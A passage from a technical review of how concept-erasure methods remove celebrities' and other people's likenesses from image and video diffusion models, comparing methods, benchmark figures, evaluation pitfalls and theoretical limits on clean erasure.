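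The correction also reacts to some descriptions that don't name the target. For Elon Musk, "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal his name did.

The sparse autoencoder has a narrower benefit than its role in the design suggests. Shivam and colleagues erased the targets slightly better when they applied the same correction directly to the text encoder's numbers, without the autoencoder. But the autoencoder better preserved the faces of people similar to the targets, whose average similarity to their pictures from before the correction was 0.848 with it and 0.722 without it.

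Training the autoencoder took about two hours, and erasing each additional person requires only about 925 kilobytes of stored statistics. Shivam and colleagues intend the method for hosted services, since anyone who runs the code can switch it off.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, offer an explanation of why similar people suffer. The direction associated with a name contains what is distinctive about the person, but also what all faces share, and removing the whole direction removes both. Their remedy uses a few retained people to find the shared part. If B holds those people's values, one per row, M is their number and t is the target's direction, the corrected direction is

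d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

Suppose the first entry stands for faces in general and the second for one individual. The target is t = (1, 1), two retained people both have the vector (3, 0), and γ = 1. The matrix in brackets then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so d = (0.1, 1). The edit therefore acts almost entirely on the individual part.

In tests on cartoon characters, erasing Snoopy this way changed Mickey Mouse less than removing the whole direction did. However, erasing both characters together made Mickey harder to remove than with the older method.

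### The usual test

Researchers normally generate pictures from simple prompts that contain a celebrity's name and run a celebrity classifier on the results. Target accuracy is the share of pictures for erased names in which the classifier recognises the right person, so lower is better. Retained accuracy is the same share for people who should remain, so higher is better. Many studies combine the two as a harmonic mean:

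H = 2 / (1/(1 − target accuracy) + 1/retained accuracy)

A method that erases everyone, with a target accuracy of 0 and a retained accuracy of 20 per cent, gets an H of only 33 per cent. The harmonic mean is therefore low when a method succeeds at one task by failing at the other.

A third group of measures concerns ordinary pictures. The CLIP score rates how well a picture fits its prompt. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower value means they are more alike. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a viewer, so testers can use it to compare the same scene generated before and after the edit.

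### Results from one celebrity to a hundred

Farashah and colleagues erased one, five and ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each setting used 250 prompts for the erased people and 2,500 for the same 100 retained celebrities. In the original model, 89.8 per cent of the pictures of retained celebrities were recognisable. With the erasure method TEA, that figure was 89.7 per cent after one erasure and 82.6 per cent after ten, while fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures of erased people were recognisable in any setting. Another method, GLoCE, adds a small module for each erased person that acts only on matching parts of the picture. It preserved the retained celebrities better than TEA as more people were erased, but left 5.2 per cent of the pictures of erased people recognisable at both five and ten erasures. The one-person setting tested only Melania Trump, so it doesn't show how much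 results vary from person to person.

Sun and colleagues tested longer lists on the same model. The table gives target accuracy followed by retained accuracy, in per cent. The RECE method builds on UCE's calculation.

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.4 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.5 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
| ESD | 9.8 / 34.9 | 26.2 / 34.5 | 18.8 / 24.2 |
| UCE | 2.5 / 90.9 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 58.7 / 76.8 |
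| RECE | 0.3 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 36.2 | 0.0 / 21.8 |
| MACE | 1.9 / 96.7 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.6 |
| OCE | 0.6 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 95.9 | 3.4 / 94.4 |

UCE works well for ten people but fails for a hundred, as one would expect if conflicts between names accumulate. RECE fails in the opposite way, erasing all the targets but also most other celebrities, and its pictures of everyday scenes become much worse. Only methods designed for long lists still work at that scale, and even they get worse at both erasing the targets and preserving everything else as the list grows.

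These figures are not directly comparable with those of Farashah and colleagues. Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same classifier, yet the unedited model's retained accuracy was 97.5 per cent in one study and 89.8 per cent in the other. The studies may have retained different celebrities or treated pictures without a face differently.

A different evaluation method also gives less favorable results. Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities and had a vision-language model rate how closely each result resembled the real person, with ratings converted to a 0–100 scale. With ESD, training on varied prompts lowered the score for erased people from 11.8 to 5.5 and raised the score for retained people from 31.7 to 46.2. When applied to UCE, a related technique lowered the score for erased people from 4.5 to 2.8, but also lowered the score for retained people from 31.4 to 24.4. Developers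 therefore can't assume that more varied training examples will reduce the damage to images of people they want to retain.

Shivam and colleagues tested how erasing a person affects pictures of similar people, who are the most likely to be altered by mistake. They built 4,000 prompts from Celeb-100, a list of 100 celebrities, but erased only eight of those celebrities. For each of the eight, they chose four similar people, such as Joe Biden for Barack Obama. Using face embeddings, they compared each picture with the one the unedited model made from the same prompt and starting noise. Average similarity was 0.16 for the erased people and 0.76 for the similar people. They then subtracted the average change in the similar people's faces from the change in the erased people's faces. On this measure, their method scored 0.64, UCE 0.54 and ESD 0.14. Because the comparison uses no real photographs,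 it can show that a face changed, but not whether the original picture looked like the person or whether the new one still does.

### Two people in one picture

A user may ask for a picture of an erased person beside somebody else. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tests this with prompts of the form "an image of [target] and [retained]". The targets were Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton. The paper's method, NLCE, weakens the target's name in the cross-attention layers, finds the patches of the picture that still respond to it, and sets the model's internal features there to zero.

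Averaged over the three targets, UCE left the erased person recognisable in 0.7 per cent of pictures but the companion in only 58 per cent. For MACE, the figures were 6 and 71 per cent. The two methods that confine their edits to part of the picture, GLoCE and NLCE, each kept the companion recognisable in 95 per cent of pictures, and left the erased person recognisable in 0.7 and 0.4 per cent respectively.

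Drawing two celebrities together is harder than drawing one, so the original model could cause some of the failures. But two methods kept the companion in 95 per cent of pictures, so the edits must cause most of the losses under UCE and MACE. A method that looks precise on pictures of one person may be much less precise in group scenes.

### How a good score can mislead

An erasure method can reach a target accuracy of zero without producing a new face, because the benchmark of Farashah and colleagues counts a picture in which the software finds no face as "not recognised", and therefore as a success. With ESD, only 66 to 74 per cent of pictures for erased names contained a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8 per cent for TEA and above 98 per cent for UCE and GLoCE.

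Suppose a model generates 250 pictures for an erased actor. Of these, 175 contain a face, and the classifier recognises the actor in 14. Target accuracy is 14/250, or 5.6 per cent, but the classifier recognises the actor in 14/175, or 8 per cent, of the pictures with a face. A tester should report both figures and the share of pictures that contain a face.

If a picture shows no face, nobody can recognise the person unless hair, clothing or a tattoo gives them away. But the picture is spoiled for a user who wanted a portrait, and the person might reappear if another prompt brought the face back. Faces also go missing with newer methods. Shivam and colleagues could not detect a face in 20.8 per cent of their pictures of erased people, compared with 3.4 per cent of their pictures of similar people. Their similarity score of 0.16 covers only the 38 pictures of erased people in which they detected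 a face.

Target accuracy also falls to zero if an edit replaces one actor with another, even though the generator still depicts a real person who never agreed to it. Most of these studies use the same GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which recognizes only the people on its list, so they provide hardly any evidence about a local politician whose face a model has learned.

Averages can also hide the people for whom erasure failed, so someone who asked a maker to erase her would want to see her own result. With 100 erased celebrities, Sun and colleagues generated 500 pictures, or five per person. OCE's target accuracy of 3.4 per cent amounts to about 17 pictures in which erasure failed. Those could be spread over 17 people, or 15 of them could be of just three people, for whom erasure failed every time.

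A handful of prompt templates resembles what a casual user would type, but low target accuracy on them does not show that the weights no longer hold the face.

### Newer and faster models

Nearly all these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. UCE, MACE and several of the run-time methods make changes in its separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX.1 lacks. To adapt OCE to FLUX.1, Sun and colleagues instead edited layers that process the text embeddings. In their example pictures, prompts for Elon Musk no longer produce him, but examples do not establish a failure rate.

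Edits to the text encoder should transfer more easily, because different generators often share the same encoder. Farashah and colleagues trained encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and moved them to FLUX.1 without further training. On prompts designed to produce nudity, detections fell from 66 to 25 per cent. The result is encouraging, but their tests on newer models covered nudity and artistic style, not people, and erasing a name requires a much finer distinction.

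Models also differ in how well they depict a given person before any erasure. Alper and colleagues found that the FLUX.1 models drew some celebrities poorly whom SDXL drew well. If a model never learned a face, any erasure method will appear to succeed, so testers should report target accuracy both before and after the erasure.

Fast models raise a different difficulty. Developers often distil a generator so that it needs two to eight denoising steps instead of 50 or more. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why this disrupts fine-tuning. In an ordinary diffusion model, errors in the noise and in the clean picture are linked by

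squared picture error = ((1 − a)/a) × squared noise error

where √a is the clean picture's weight in the noised mixture. Training on the noise therefore also trains the picture. Some few-step models calculate their result as a blend of that clean-picture estimate and the noisy input, so the equation no longer holds. An erasure loss based on noise then trains something other than what the user sees.

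The alternative method uses pairs of generated pictures, one showing the target and one with the same layout but a different person, and trains the model to favour the second. It measures how closely the model's predictions agree at two neighbouring noise levels, rather than the model's error in predicting noise. This agreement is what lets such models generate pictures in few steps. The method takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

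Patel and colleagues tested erasing Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt from two four-step models. On the newer model, the classifier recognised Jolie in 61 per cent of pictures before the edit and other celebrities in 68 per cent. UCE and every version of ESD cut Jolie's recognition rate to zero, but the rate for other celebrities also fell, to 26 per cent with UCE and to between 0.4 and 20 per cent with ESD. The new method also cut Jolie's rate to zero and kept the others at 55 per cent. On the older model, though, the classifier still recognised her in 19 per cent of pictures after the new method was applied. A maker therefore can't assume that a method that erases someone from one version of a generator will work on the next.

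### What appears instead

Every erasure method has to give the model something to draw when a user types the erased name. The usual choice is a generic person, because that keeps the rest of the scene intact. If "a man" replaces "Henry Cavill" in a prompt for Henry Cavill waving, the model still draws a man waving. But viewers may take the stranger for the person named. A picture captioned with a little-known minister's name could mislead readers even though it shows nobody in particular.

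Replacing the erased person with another named person gives the model a more definite replacement face, but it creates the same problem for the second person unless they have consented. Sun and colleagues warn that their method may produce something between the original and the intended replacement. For faces, that could mean a blend in which viewers still recognise the erased person, or one that accidentally resembles a third person. A maker should compare the replacement faces with everyone on its protected list, not only the person it has just erased.

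It is hard to make a model return a blank image for an erased name, even though a blank seems the safest result. Pham and colleagues point out that a text encoder turns even an empty prompt into an embedding that produces a coherent picture. Steering the name away from the person without choosing a replacement may produce a landscape, a distorted figure or a face. A developer that wants users to receive no picture can do this more reliably by refusing the request outside the model.

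### From ten celebrities to everyone who asks

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to erasing long lists of people. Sun and colleagues calculated an edit for 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, compared with 30 minutes for MACE. Storage is manageable too. Shivam and colleagues keep 925 kilobytes of statistics for each person, so 10,000 people would take up about 9 gigabytes.

The model's limited capacity is a more serious constraint. A matrix that acts on embeddings with 768 entries can exactly satisfy at most 768 independent requirements, which include every name to preserve as well as every name to erase. Beyond that limit, least squares can only distribute the error among them. Methods that apply a correction only when a prompt requires it avoid part of this problem, but the directions for similar people still overlap. Shivam and colleagues found that the directions for the footballers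 Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi were more entangled than most. Results for 100 celebrities don't show what would happen with 10,000.

Testing also becomes slow. At 50 pictures per person, checking 10,000 erased people takes 500,000 pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 9.5 seconds per picture on the hardware Shivam and colleagues used, so one such processor would need 55 days, not counting tests of retained people. The maker would have to repeat the tests for each new model, and perhaps after each large batch of erasure requests, because a later edit can disturb an earlier one.

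If a model associates the name "Chris Evans" with the actor, erasing it does nothing for a private person with the same name, and it stops users from depicting the actor even where that is legitimate. Before accepting a request, the maker therefore has to find out whether the model has learned to depict that particular person, which requires a photograph and some proof of identity. The model will not have learned to depict most private people, so erasure cannot help them.

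The case for erasing people one at a time weakens as more of them ask to be removed. After ten removals, a generator can still draw almost any celebrity. If most of the people it has learned to depict want to be removed, it makes more sense to break the link between names and faces entirely and restore it only for those who have agreed to be depicted.

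## Checking whether an erased person is really gone

If a generator has been edited to erase an actor and now responds to his name with a stranger's face, the edit may have destroyed what the model learned about his face, or it may only have broken the link between the name and the face. Pictures made from his name look much the same in both cases. The difference matters when a user tries to produce the face without using the name, or modifies the model.

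### Avoidance and removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways in which an edit can work. Avoidance steers the model away from a concept when a prompt asks for it. Removal makes the model unlikely to produce the concept under any prompt. Bayes' rule shows how they differ:

P(face | prompt) = P(face) × P(prompt | face) / P(prompt)

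Avoidance changes P(prompt | face), which measures how well the name fits the face, while removal lowers P(face), the chance that the model draws the face without a prompt.

Suppose a model draws a certain actor in 1 per cent of its unprompted portraits. The fit between his name and his face is 0.9, and the fit between his name and anyone else's face is 0.001. When prompted with his name, the model draws him with a probability of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90 per cent. An avoidance edit lowers the fit between his name and his face to 0.001, and the probability falls to 1 per cent. A removal edit keeps that fit at 0.9 but cuts his share of unprompted portraits to 1 in 100,000, and the probability falls to 0.9 per cent. A tester who types only his name can't tell these edits apart. But if the title of his best-known role fits his face as well as his name originally did, prompting with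 that title still produces him 90 per cent of the time after avoidance, and 0.9 per cent of the time after removal.

Lu and colleagues compared seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, testing them on ten kinds of object and three art styles, but no people. With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to work, and a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4 per cent of pictures. In further tests, ESD and UCE behaved like avoidance, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the target, behaved like removal. Task vectors, which train a copy to draw the target better and then shift the original's weights the opposite way, mostly behaved like removal too, but looked thorough in some tests and not in others. Results were also mixed for MACE, RECE and STEREO, the last of which trains the model to resist recovery. Lu and colleagues conclude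 that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

The pictures that replace the target offer a clue to whether it was really removed. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one substitute, usually something close to the target, while ESD produced varied pictures like those a model makes without a prompt. Removal also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52 per cent of pictures after gradient ascent, compared with 75 per cent after UCE.

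The variety of the generated faces is hard to use as a clue when the erased concept is a person. Alper and colleagues found that a model tends to invent varied faces for a name it has never learned, so variety could mean either that the face is gone or that the model is avoiding it. Many developers also choose the replacement, which affects variety regardless of how much of the original face remains. A name redirected to "a man" should produce many different men, while a name redirected to one particular actor should produce the same face each time.

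### Who can reach what remains

Evaluations have repeatedly recovered supposedly erased concepts, according to the review of earlier work in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026). How much this matters depends on who controls the model.

On a hosted service, where users can't access the weights, avoidance may be enough if it works across the requests people actually make. The maker can also look for failures and correct them. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, did this for nudity in a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with UCE. Explicit prompts still produced nudity in 16.2 per cent of pictures. After a second edit aimed at the failures Zhu had found, a detector flagged none of 1,500 new pictures. Another detector, which Zhu had not used to build the repair, flagged 0.13 per cent, down from 21.8 per cent.

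When a maker publishes a model's weights, later fixes don't change the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also undo an edit, or teach the model a face again even after it has been completely removed. Removing someone from an open-weight model therefore makes them harder to depict, but not impossible.

### A limit on clean erasure

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that an edit cannot remove one concept completely while leaving everything else unchanged if the model represents that concept and others in overlapping ways.

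They record the numbers that one cross-attention layer produces halfway through generation, and average them into a single list for each prompt. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions. All the points from prompts that produce horses, with a small margin around each, form the horse region. The overlap coefficient is

κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy / volume of the target's region

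κ is the fraction of the target concept's region that related concepts share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Nobody can measure these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ by sampling 50 prompts per concept and counting how many of the target's points lie close to a point from a related concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this gives 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs.

Two more quantities describe the edit. The leak rate ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. The disturbance γ is a ceiling on how far the edit moves the points for other concepts, on average. The theorem states that

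γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as its point moves.

The proof starts from a model that always draws a horse when the point lies in the horse region. After the edit, the chance of drawing a horse there is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε. The main assumption is smoothness, meaning that moving a point changes this chance by at most L times the distance moved. Each point must therefore have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. The proof also assumes that this minimum applies throughout the region, including the part horses share with donkeys, and that prompts for other concepts land in the shared part at least a fraction κ of the time. Multiplying the minimum distance by κ gives the bound.

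Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174 from pairs of prompts. To keep the leak rate ε to 5 per cent, each point in the target's region has to move by at least 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 5.5. The average disturbance to other concepts, γ, is then at least 0.81 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 for horses, but only 0.27 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for castles. If ε is zero and there is any overlap, γ cannot be zero, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both be achieved.

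The last assumption is the weakest. κ measures how much of the horse region other concepts share, not how often prompts for other concepts land there. If a model can draw 1,000 other concepts and only seven resemble horses, fewer than 1 per cent of prompts spread evenly over them can land in the overlap, however large κ is. The measurements fit this objection. When STEREO erased horses, points for ponies, donkeys and deer moved by about 9.0 on average, well above 4.4, while points for castles and cars moved by only 2.1. The bound is more convincing for concepts close to the erased one than for everything else a model can draw.

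A point can also move without spoiling the picture. Smoothness limits how much a picture's content can change for a given move, but it sets no minimum, so a donkey's point could move by 4.4 and the model could still draw a donkey. The theorem shows that some internal change is unavoidable if its assumptions hold, but only experiments can show whether the model stops drawing donkeys.

### Thirteen methods tested

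Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. Direct prompts named the target, and indirect prompts mentioned only things that usually appear with it, such as a jockey and a racetrack for a horse. A classifier with 65 labels judged the resulting images. The neighbour preservation score is the rate at which it recognised related concepts after the edit, as a percentage of the rate before. If it recognised donkeys in 80 per cent of the relevant images before the edit and 20 per cent after, the score for donkeys is 25.

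The table gives averages over the five targets for eight of the methods, in per cent.

| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | 19.4 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 17.4 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 19.3 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 8.6 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 0.4 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
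| RECE | 0.6 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

STEREO erased the target most effectively when prompts named them. Its indirect recovery rate was 3.5 per cent, but it scored only 18.0 on neighbour preservation. SEOT, which adjusts the text embedding while the model runs, scored 85.1 on neighbour preservation but had an indirect recovery rate of 24.5 per cent. None of the thirteen methods averaged both more than 90 per cent erasure on direct prompts and more than 80 on neighbour preservation.

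STEREO damages neighbours more than thorough erasure requires, though. SLD and RECE both left less indirect recovery and preserved neighbours about three times as well. On castles, STEREO scored only 32.0 for preserving neighbours, while AdvUnlearn scored 83.1, erased the target completely on direct prompts and left 1 per cent indirect recovery. Some methods do far more damage than the minimum the theorem sets.

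Overlap predicted where clean erasure was possible. Wang and colleagues later added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars as targets, and tested four methods. For single targets, only castles and snakes, which have the lowest overlap, ever passed both 90 per cent erasure and 80 on neighbour preservation. But among the five added targets, average neighbour preservation fell only from 65.0 for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for cars (κ = 0.83).

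The choice of neighbours makes these results harder to interpret. The neighbours for "dog" were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, all of which are dogs. The classifier has separate labels for them, so it counts a labrador as a preserved neighbour rather than a failed erasure. STEREO's score of 1.8 for dogs is very poor on this test, but a maker who wanted no dogs at all would consider it a success. Part of the measured conflict therefore comes from asking a method to erase a category and keep its members.

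Newer models may not be easier to edit. When Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase dogs, direct erasure was similar on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX (75, 77 and 78 per cent), but neighbour preservation fell from 93.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 77.1 on SDXL and 35.6 on FLUX. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the models draw different kinds of pictures. They also could not measure κ reliably on FLUX, because their substitute measure was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

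### Are faces harder to separate than animals?

All these targets are categories of object, and Wang and colleagues say they did not test identities. The theory gives some reason to expect worse results for people. Faces have the same parts in nearly the same arrangement, so one actor's region may overlap with those of thousands of others. On the other hand, no person is a subcategory of another, so erasing one actor never logically requires erasing a second, whereas erasing dogs requires erasing labradors.

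Some celebrity results support the worry. Upman and colleagues found that Bruce Lee was easy to separate from other people but Melania Trump was harder. Their run-time method is designed to preserve what faces have in common. The CLIP score for the erased name, which is lower when erasure is stronger, fell from 30.8 to 18.4 for Lee but only from 29.8 to 21.9 for Trump. Erasing Lee with their method changed pictures of Tom Cruise less than half as much as erasing him with an older method that removes a person's whole direction. Erasing Trump with their method changed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more than the older method did.

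Protecting people who resemble the target from erasure can also weaken the target's erasure. When Upman and colleagues built their protected group from people related to Lee, his score in a smaller test rose from 17.2 to 22.9, meaning weaker erasure. One would expect this if the model's representations of similar people overlap.

Erasing one person can also make it harder for a model to depict someone who shares part of their name. *Set You Straight* (2025) describes an attempt to erase 100 celebrities and keep 100 others. John Lennon was hard to preserve because he shares a first name with John Wayne, who was on the erased list, though their faces are easy to tell apart. An evaluator who picks only lookalikes as neighbours would miss this damage.

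Other results suggest that developers can suppress many faces and keep most of the rest. *SELECT* (2025) divided 200 celebrities into an erased group and a retained group, and chose a separate replacement for each erased person instead of using "a person" for everyone. With one underlying erasure method, separate replacements raised the harmonic mean of erasure and retention from 82.0 to 88.0. A method would score 88 if 10 per cent of the erased people's pictures and 86 per cent of the retained people's pictures were still recognisable. With MACE, separate replacements lowered the mean slightly, from 87.3 to 86.3, because stronger erasure reduced retention somewhat.

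The celebrity results look better than most of the animal results, but the celebrity tests are easier. The benchmarks mostly use prompts that contain the person's name, so they have no equivalent of the indirect prompts. They also don't select the retained people for their closeness to the erased ones, so they include only a mild version of the neighbour test. A fair comparison would estimate κ for each celebrity, choose neighbours by face, name and profession, and add prompts that refer to the person by a role or office. Until someone runs that comparison, the claim that faces are worse than animals remains plausible but unproven, despite the good celebrity scores.

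### The case for suppression

Developers of erasure methods can reply that the trade-off is improving, and there is still a lot of room for better methods even though there is a limit none can cross. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, TRUST, a newer method that changes only the parts of the network most associated with the target, erased about as well as SalUn on direct prompts (94.2 per cent against 93.7) but scored much higher on neighbour preservation (76.4 against 58.4). CPE, which was designed to protect other concepts, came within 0.2 points of STEREO's direct erasure score and scored 71.9 on neighbour preservation.

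They can also reply that a hosted service doesn't need to remove a person from the model completely. Suppose an erased actor still appears in 3.5 per cent of pictures from indirect prompts, and a face check on finished pictures misses one in twenty of those. If the failures are independent, about 0.18 per cent of such requests produce his likeness, which is probably tolerable for casual users. A determined user who makes 100 such requests still has a 16 per cent chance of getting at least one likeness, compared with 97 per cent without the face check. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an unusual angle or style could get past both the edit and the check.

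Upman and colleagues' method suits a hosted service because it adds only 0.7 per cent to the time taken to generate each picture. In a published model, it would leave all the learned information about the person's face in the model file.

### Reading the signs

An evaluator should first find out what the developer changed. If the model's weights are unchanged, it still has what it learned about the person, and the method only avoids depicting them, whatever tests of its images show. Changed weights don't prove that the person is gone, because UCE and ESD also change weights and can still leave the person in the model.

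A model may still be able to draw an erased person but avoid doing so. The clearest sign of this is that prompts that don't name the person produce their likeness more often than chance resemblance would explain. Finding no likeness is weaker evidence that the model can't draw the face. If none appears in 1,500 pictures, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 0.2 per cent (3 divided by 1,500), and that figure covers only the kinds of prompt in the test.

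Large differences between sets of prompts also point to avoidance. Zhu tested SLD, which steers the model away from nudity at run time, and a detector flagged 14.1 per cent of pictures from a standard set of suggestive prompts. With explicit prompts the share rose to 85.5 per cent, close to the unedited model's 88.2 per cent. RECE, which changes the weights, had 1.4 per cent of its pictures flagged with both sets. From a difference as large as SLD's, an evaluator can conclude that the safeguard depends on wording and that a good score on one benchmark will not carry over to other requests. However, the finding applies to one configuration of SLD, which did very well in the animal tests, where Wang and colleagues ran it at its strongest preset.

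Damage to closely related concepts shows that an edit had wide effects, but doesn't prove that it removed its target. STEREO nearly wiped out the neighbours of several targets, yet Lu and colleagues still found traces of erased concepts in some of their tests of it.

Auditors with access to a model's weights can look for traces of an erased concept inside it. Zhu estimates a barrier from how strongly an auditor has to steer the edited model before the concept reappears. In theory, the barrier equals −ln P, where P is the chance that the model produces the concept, so a chance of one in a thousand gives 6.9 and one in a million gives 13.8. Across 18 combinations of erasure method and concept, covering objects and nudity, higher barriers went with fewer failures in ordinary use (rank correlation −0.76). Whenever Zhu compared two methods on the same concept, the one with the higher barrier failed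 less often.

Barrier values are useful only for ranking. RECE's barrier of 224.5 for nudity, taken literally, means that it would never fail, yet it failed in 1.4 per cent of pictures. A low barrier is good evidence that a model can still easily produce the concept, but a high one may only mean that the search missed an easier way to produce it. Zhu found models with high barriers that still failed other tests.

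Internal tests can also overstate how much of a concept remains after an edit. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) test edited models using information from the original model. They warn that some of a returning concept may come from this added information, so its return shows that the edited model still responds to the concept, but not that the edit left it intact. They therefore compare each result with a matched random intervention, which rarely brought the concept back. If the concept doesn't return, the evaluator can conclude only that this test did not find it at the strength used.

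The most direct test of removal is to compare the edited model with one trained without the person's photographs. That costs too much for a large generator, but the developer of an erasure method could do it with a small one, by training it on volunteers' faces and then trying to erase them.

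## Erasing people from video models

The erasure tests described so far scored still pictures. A video generator has to keep an erased person unrecognisable for a whole clip, while the head turns, the expression changes and the camera moves. A viewer can pause an 81-frame clip on the clearest frame. Viewers may also recognise someone by a walk, a habitual gesture or a voice, which still pictures don't capture.

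### Copied clips and learned people

A video model can copy the content or the motion of its training data. It copies content when it reproduces the look of a training clip, such as the same speaker at the same lectern. It copies motion when it repeats how something moved, even if the appearance is new. As with pictures, tests for copying miss a person whom the model depicts in a new scene. Copied motion could in principle reproduce someone's walk on another body, but it also includes repeated camera pans, which identify nobody. Researchers have published very little on whether video models memorise identities.

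The most direct evidence that video models can depict real people comes from erasure studies, which first have to check that the unedited model can draw the people to be erased. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a celebrity detector recognised the right person in 59.6 per cent of clips from AnimateDiff. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.6 per cent for 30 celebrities on Wan2.1, an open-weight model. These models have evidently learned some famous faces, but the figures don't show which training data the faces came from. AnimateDiff adds a motion module to Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its faces presumably come from photographs. If a developer removes an actor's film clips from the video data but builds on an image model that can already depict him, the resulting video model will probably be able to depict him too.

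### How the video methods work

Methods for erasing concepts from image models transfer poorly to video models. When Li and colleagues applied four of them directly to the video model Wan2.1 to erase everyday objects, a classifier's score for the objects fell from 77.8 per cent to 71.6 per cent with UCE and to 54.0 per cent with MACE, the most effective of the four.

One reason is that video generators usually work from long prompts, which a language model has expanded from the user's request. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, found that a video model trained to forget "beagle dog" could still draw one when the prompt also mentioned a grassy lawn. Their method fine-tunes the model away from the target with the same formula as ESD, but makes three changes:

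1. A language model writes detailed prompts around the person's name, and the original video model turns these into half-finished clips for training.
2. The model's own attention scores show which parts of each frame respond to the name. Small added layers make the edit, and training penalises any effect they have outside those parts.
3. For HunyuanVideo, which forgot many related things after a single erasure, training also holds the model's predictions for a second person close to the original ones.

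In nudity tests on HunyuanVideo, a detector flagged 12.7 per cent of frames with the full method and 50.7 per cent without the detailed prompts.

VideoEraser needs no training. It first looks for the words that evoke the target by removing each word from the prompt in turn and checking whether the prompt's average embedding moves away from the target's. Suppose the target's direction is (1, 0), so the second entry measures distance from it. If the whole prompt averages (0.6, 0.8) and the prompt without the name averages (0.1, 0.9), removing the name raises the distance from 0.8 to 0.9. This 12.5 per cent rise is well above the 1 per cent threshold for marking a word for correction.

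The software then removes the target's component from that word's embedding and projects the remainder onto the prompt's average. If the name's embedding is (1, 0.5), the removal gives (0, 0.5) and the projection gives (0.24, 0.32). The projection restores a little of the target because the prompt's average still contains it, which may partly explain why correcting words is not enough. In a test of each stage, detection of the target fell from 73.9 per cent to 48.4 per cent with the word correction alone, and to 3.9 per cent with a second stage added.

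The second stage acts during denoising. For each frame, the software calculates

noise estimate = ε(x) + w × {[ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)] − μ × [ε(x, target) − ε(x)]}

so the clip moves towards the prompt and away from the target. The strength μ grows as denoising proceeds and is the same for every frame, which prevents flicker. But it also means that the correction can't become stronger in the one frame where the face comes back.

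Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, confine the correction to the places where the person appears. They train a sparse autoencoder on the video model's internal numbers, keeping the layout of each frame intact. One branch represents the scene, and another has a separate group of features for each person to be erased. To choose a person's features, they calculate

score = m × max(0, ln(m / b))

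where m is a feature's average activation for that person and b is its highest average for the background or any other person in the set. A feature with m = 0.8 and b = 0.2 scores 1.11, while one that reacts equally to somebody else scores 0. At each denoising step, the chosen features show where the person is, and only there does the software steer towards a harmless alternative prompt.

"Any other person" here means the other people in the set, which had five members in the celebrity test. A feature that reacts to Donald Trump but not to Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth or Taylor Swift may still react to thousands of people outside the set.

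FADE varies the strength of erasure from frame to frame. It starts with a joint calculation like UCE's, then trains a small adapter for each person, whose effect depends on the position in the clip and the denoising step. Training clips have five compressed frames, and training applies an extra penalty to the three where the target is most visible. The software compares the words in each prompt with the erased names and switches on the matching adapters.

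### Results on public figures

Three of the studies used the GIPHY detector, the celebrity classifier that most image studies also used. The table gives the percentage of results in which the detector recognised the right person, before and after erasure. VideoEraser appears three times because later researchers tested it on other models.

| Method | Model | People erased | Erased people | Other people |
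|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | AnimateDiff | 5, one at a time | 59.6 → 5.0 | 63.3 → 48.3 |
| VideoEraser | CogVideoX-5B | 5, one at a time | 63.4 → 25.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 |
| EraseSAE | CogVideoX-5B | 5, one at a time | 63.4 → 8.0 | 63.4 → 58.6 |
| EraseSAE | HunyuanVideo | 5, one at a time | 67.1 → 19.2 | 67.1 → 61.5 |
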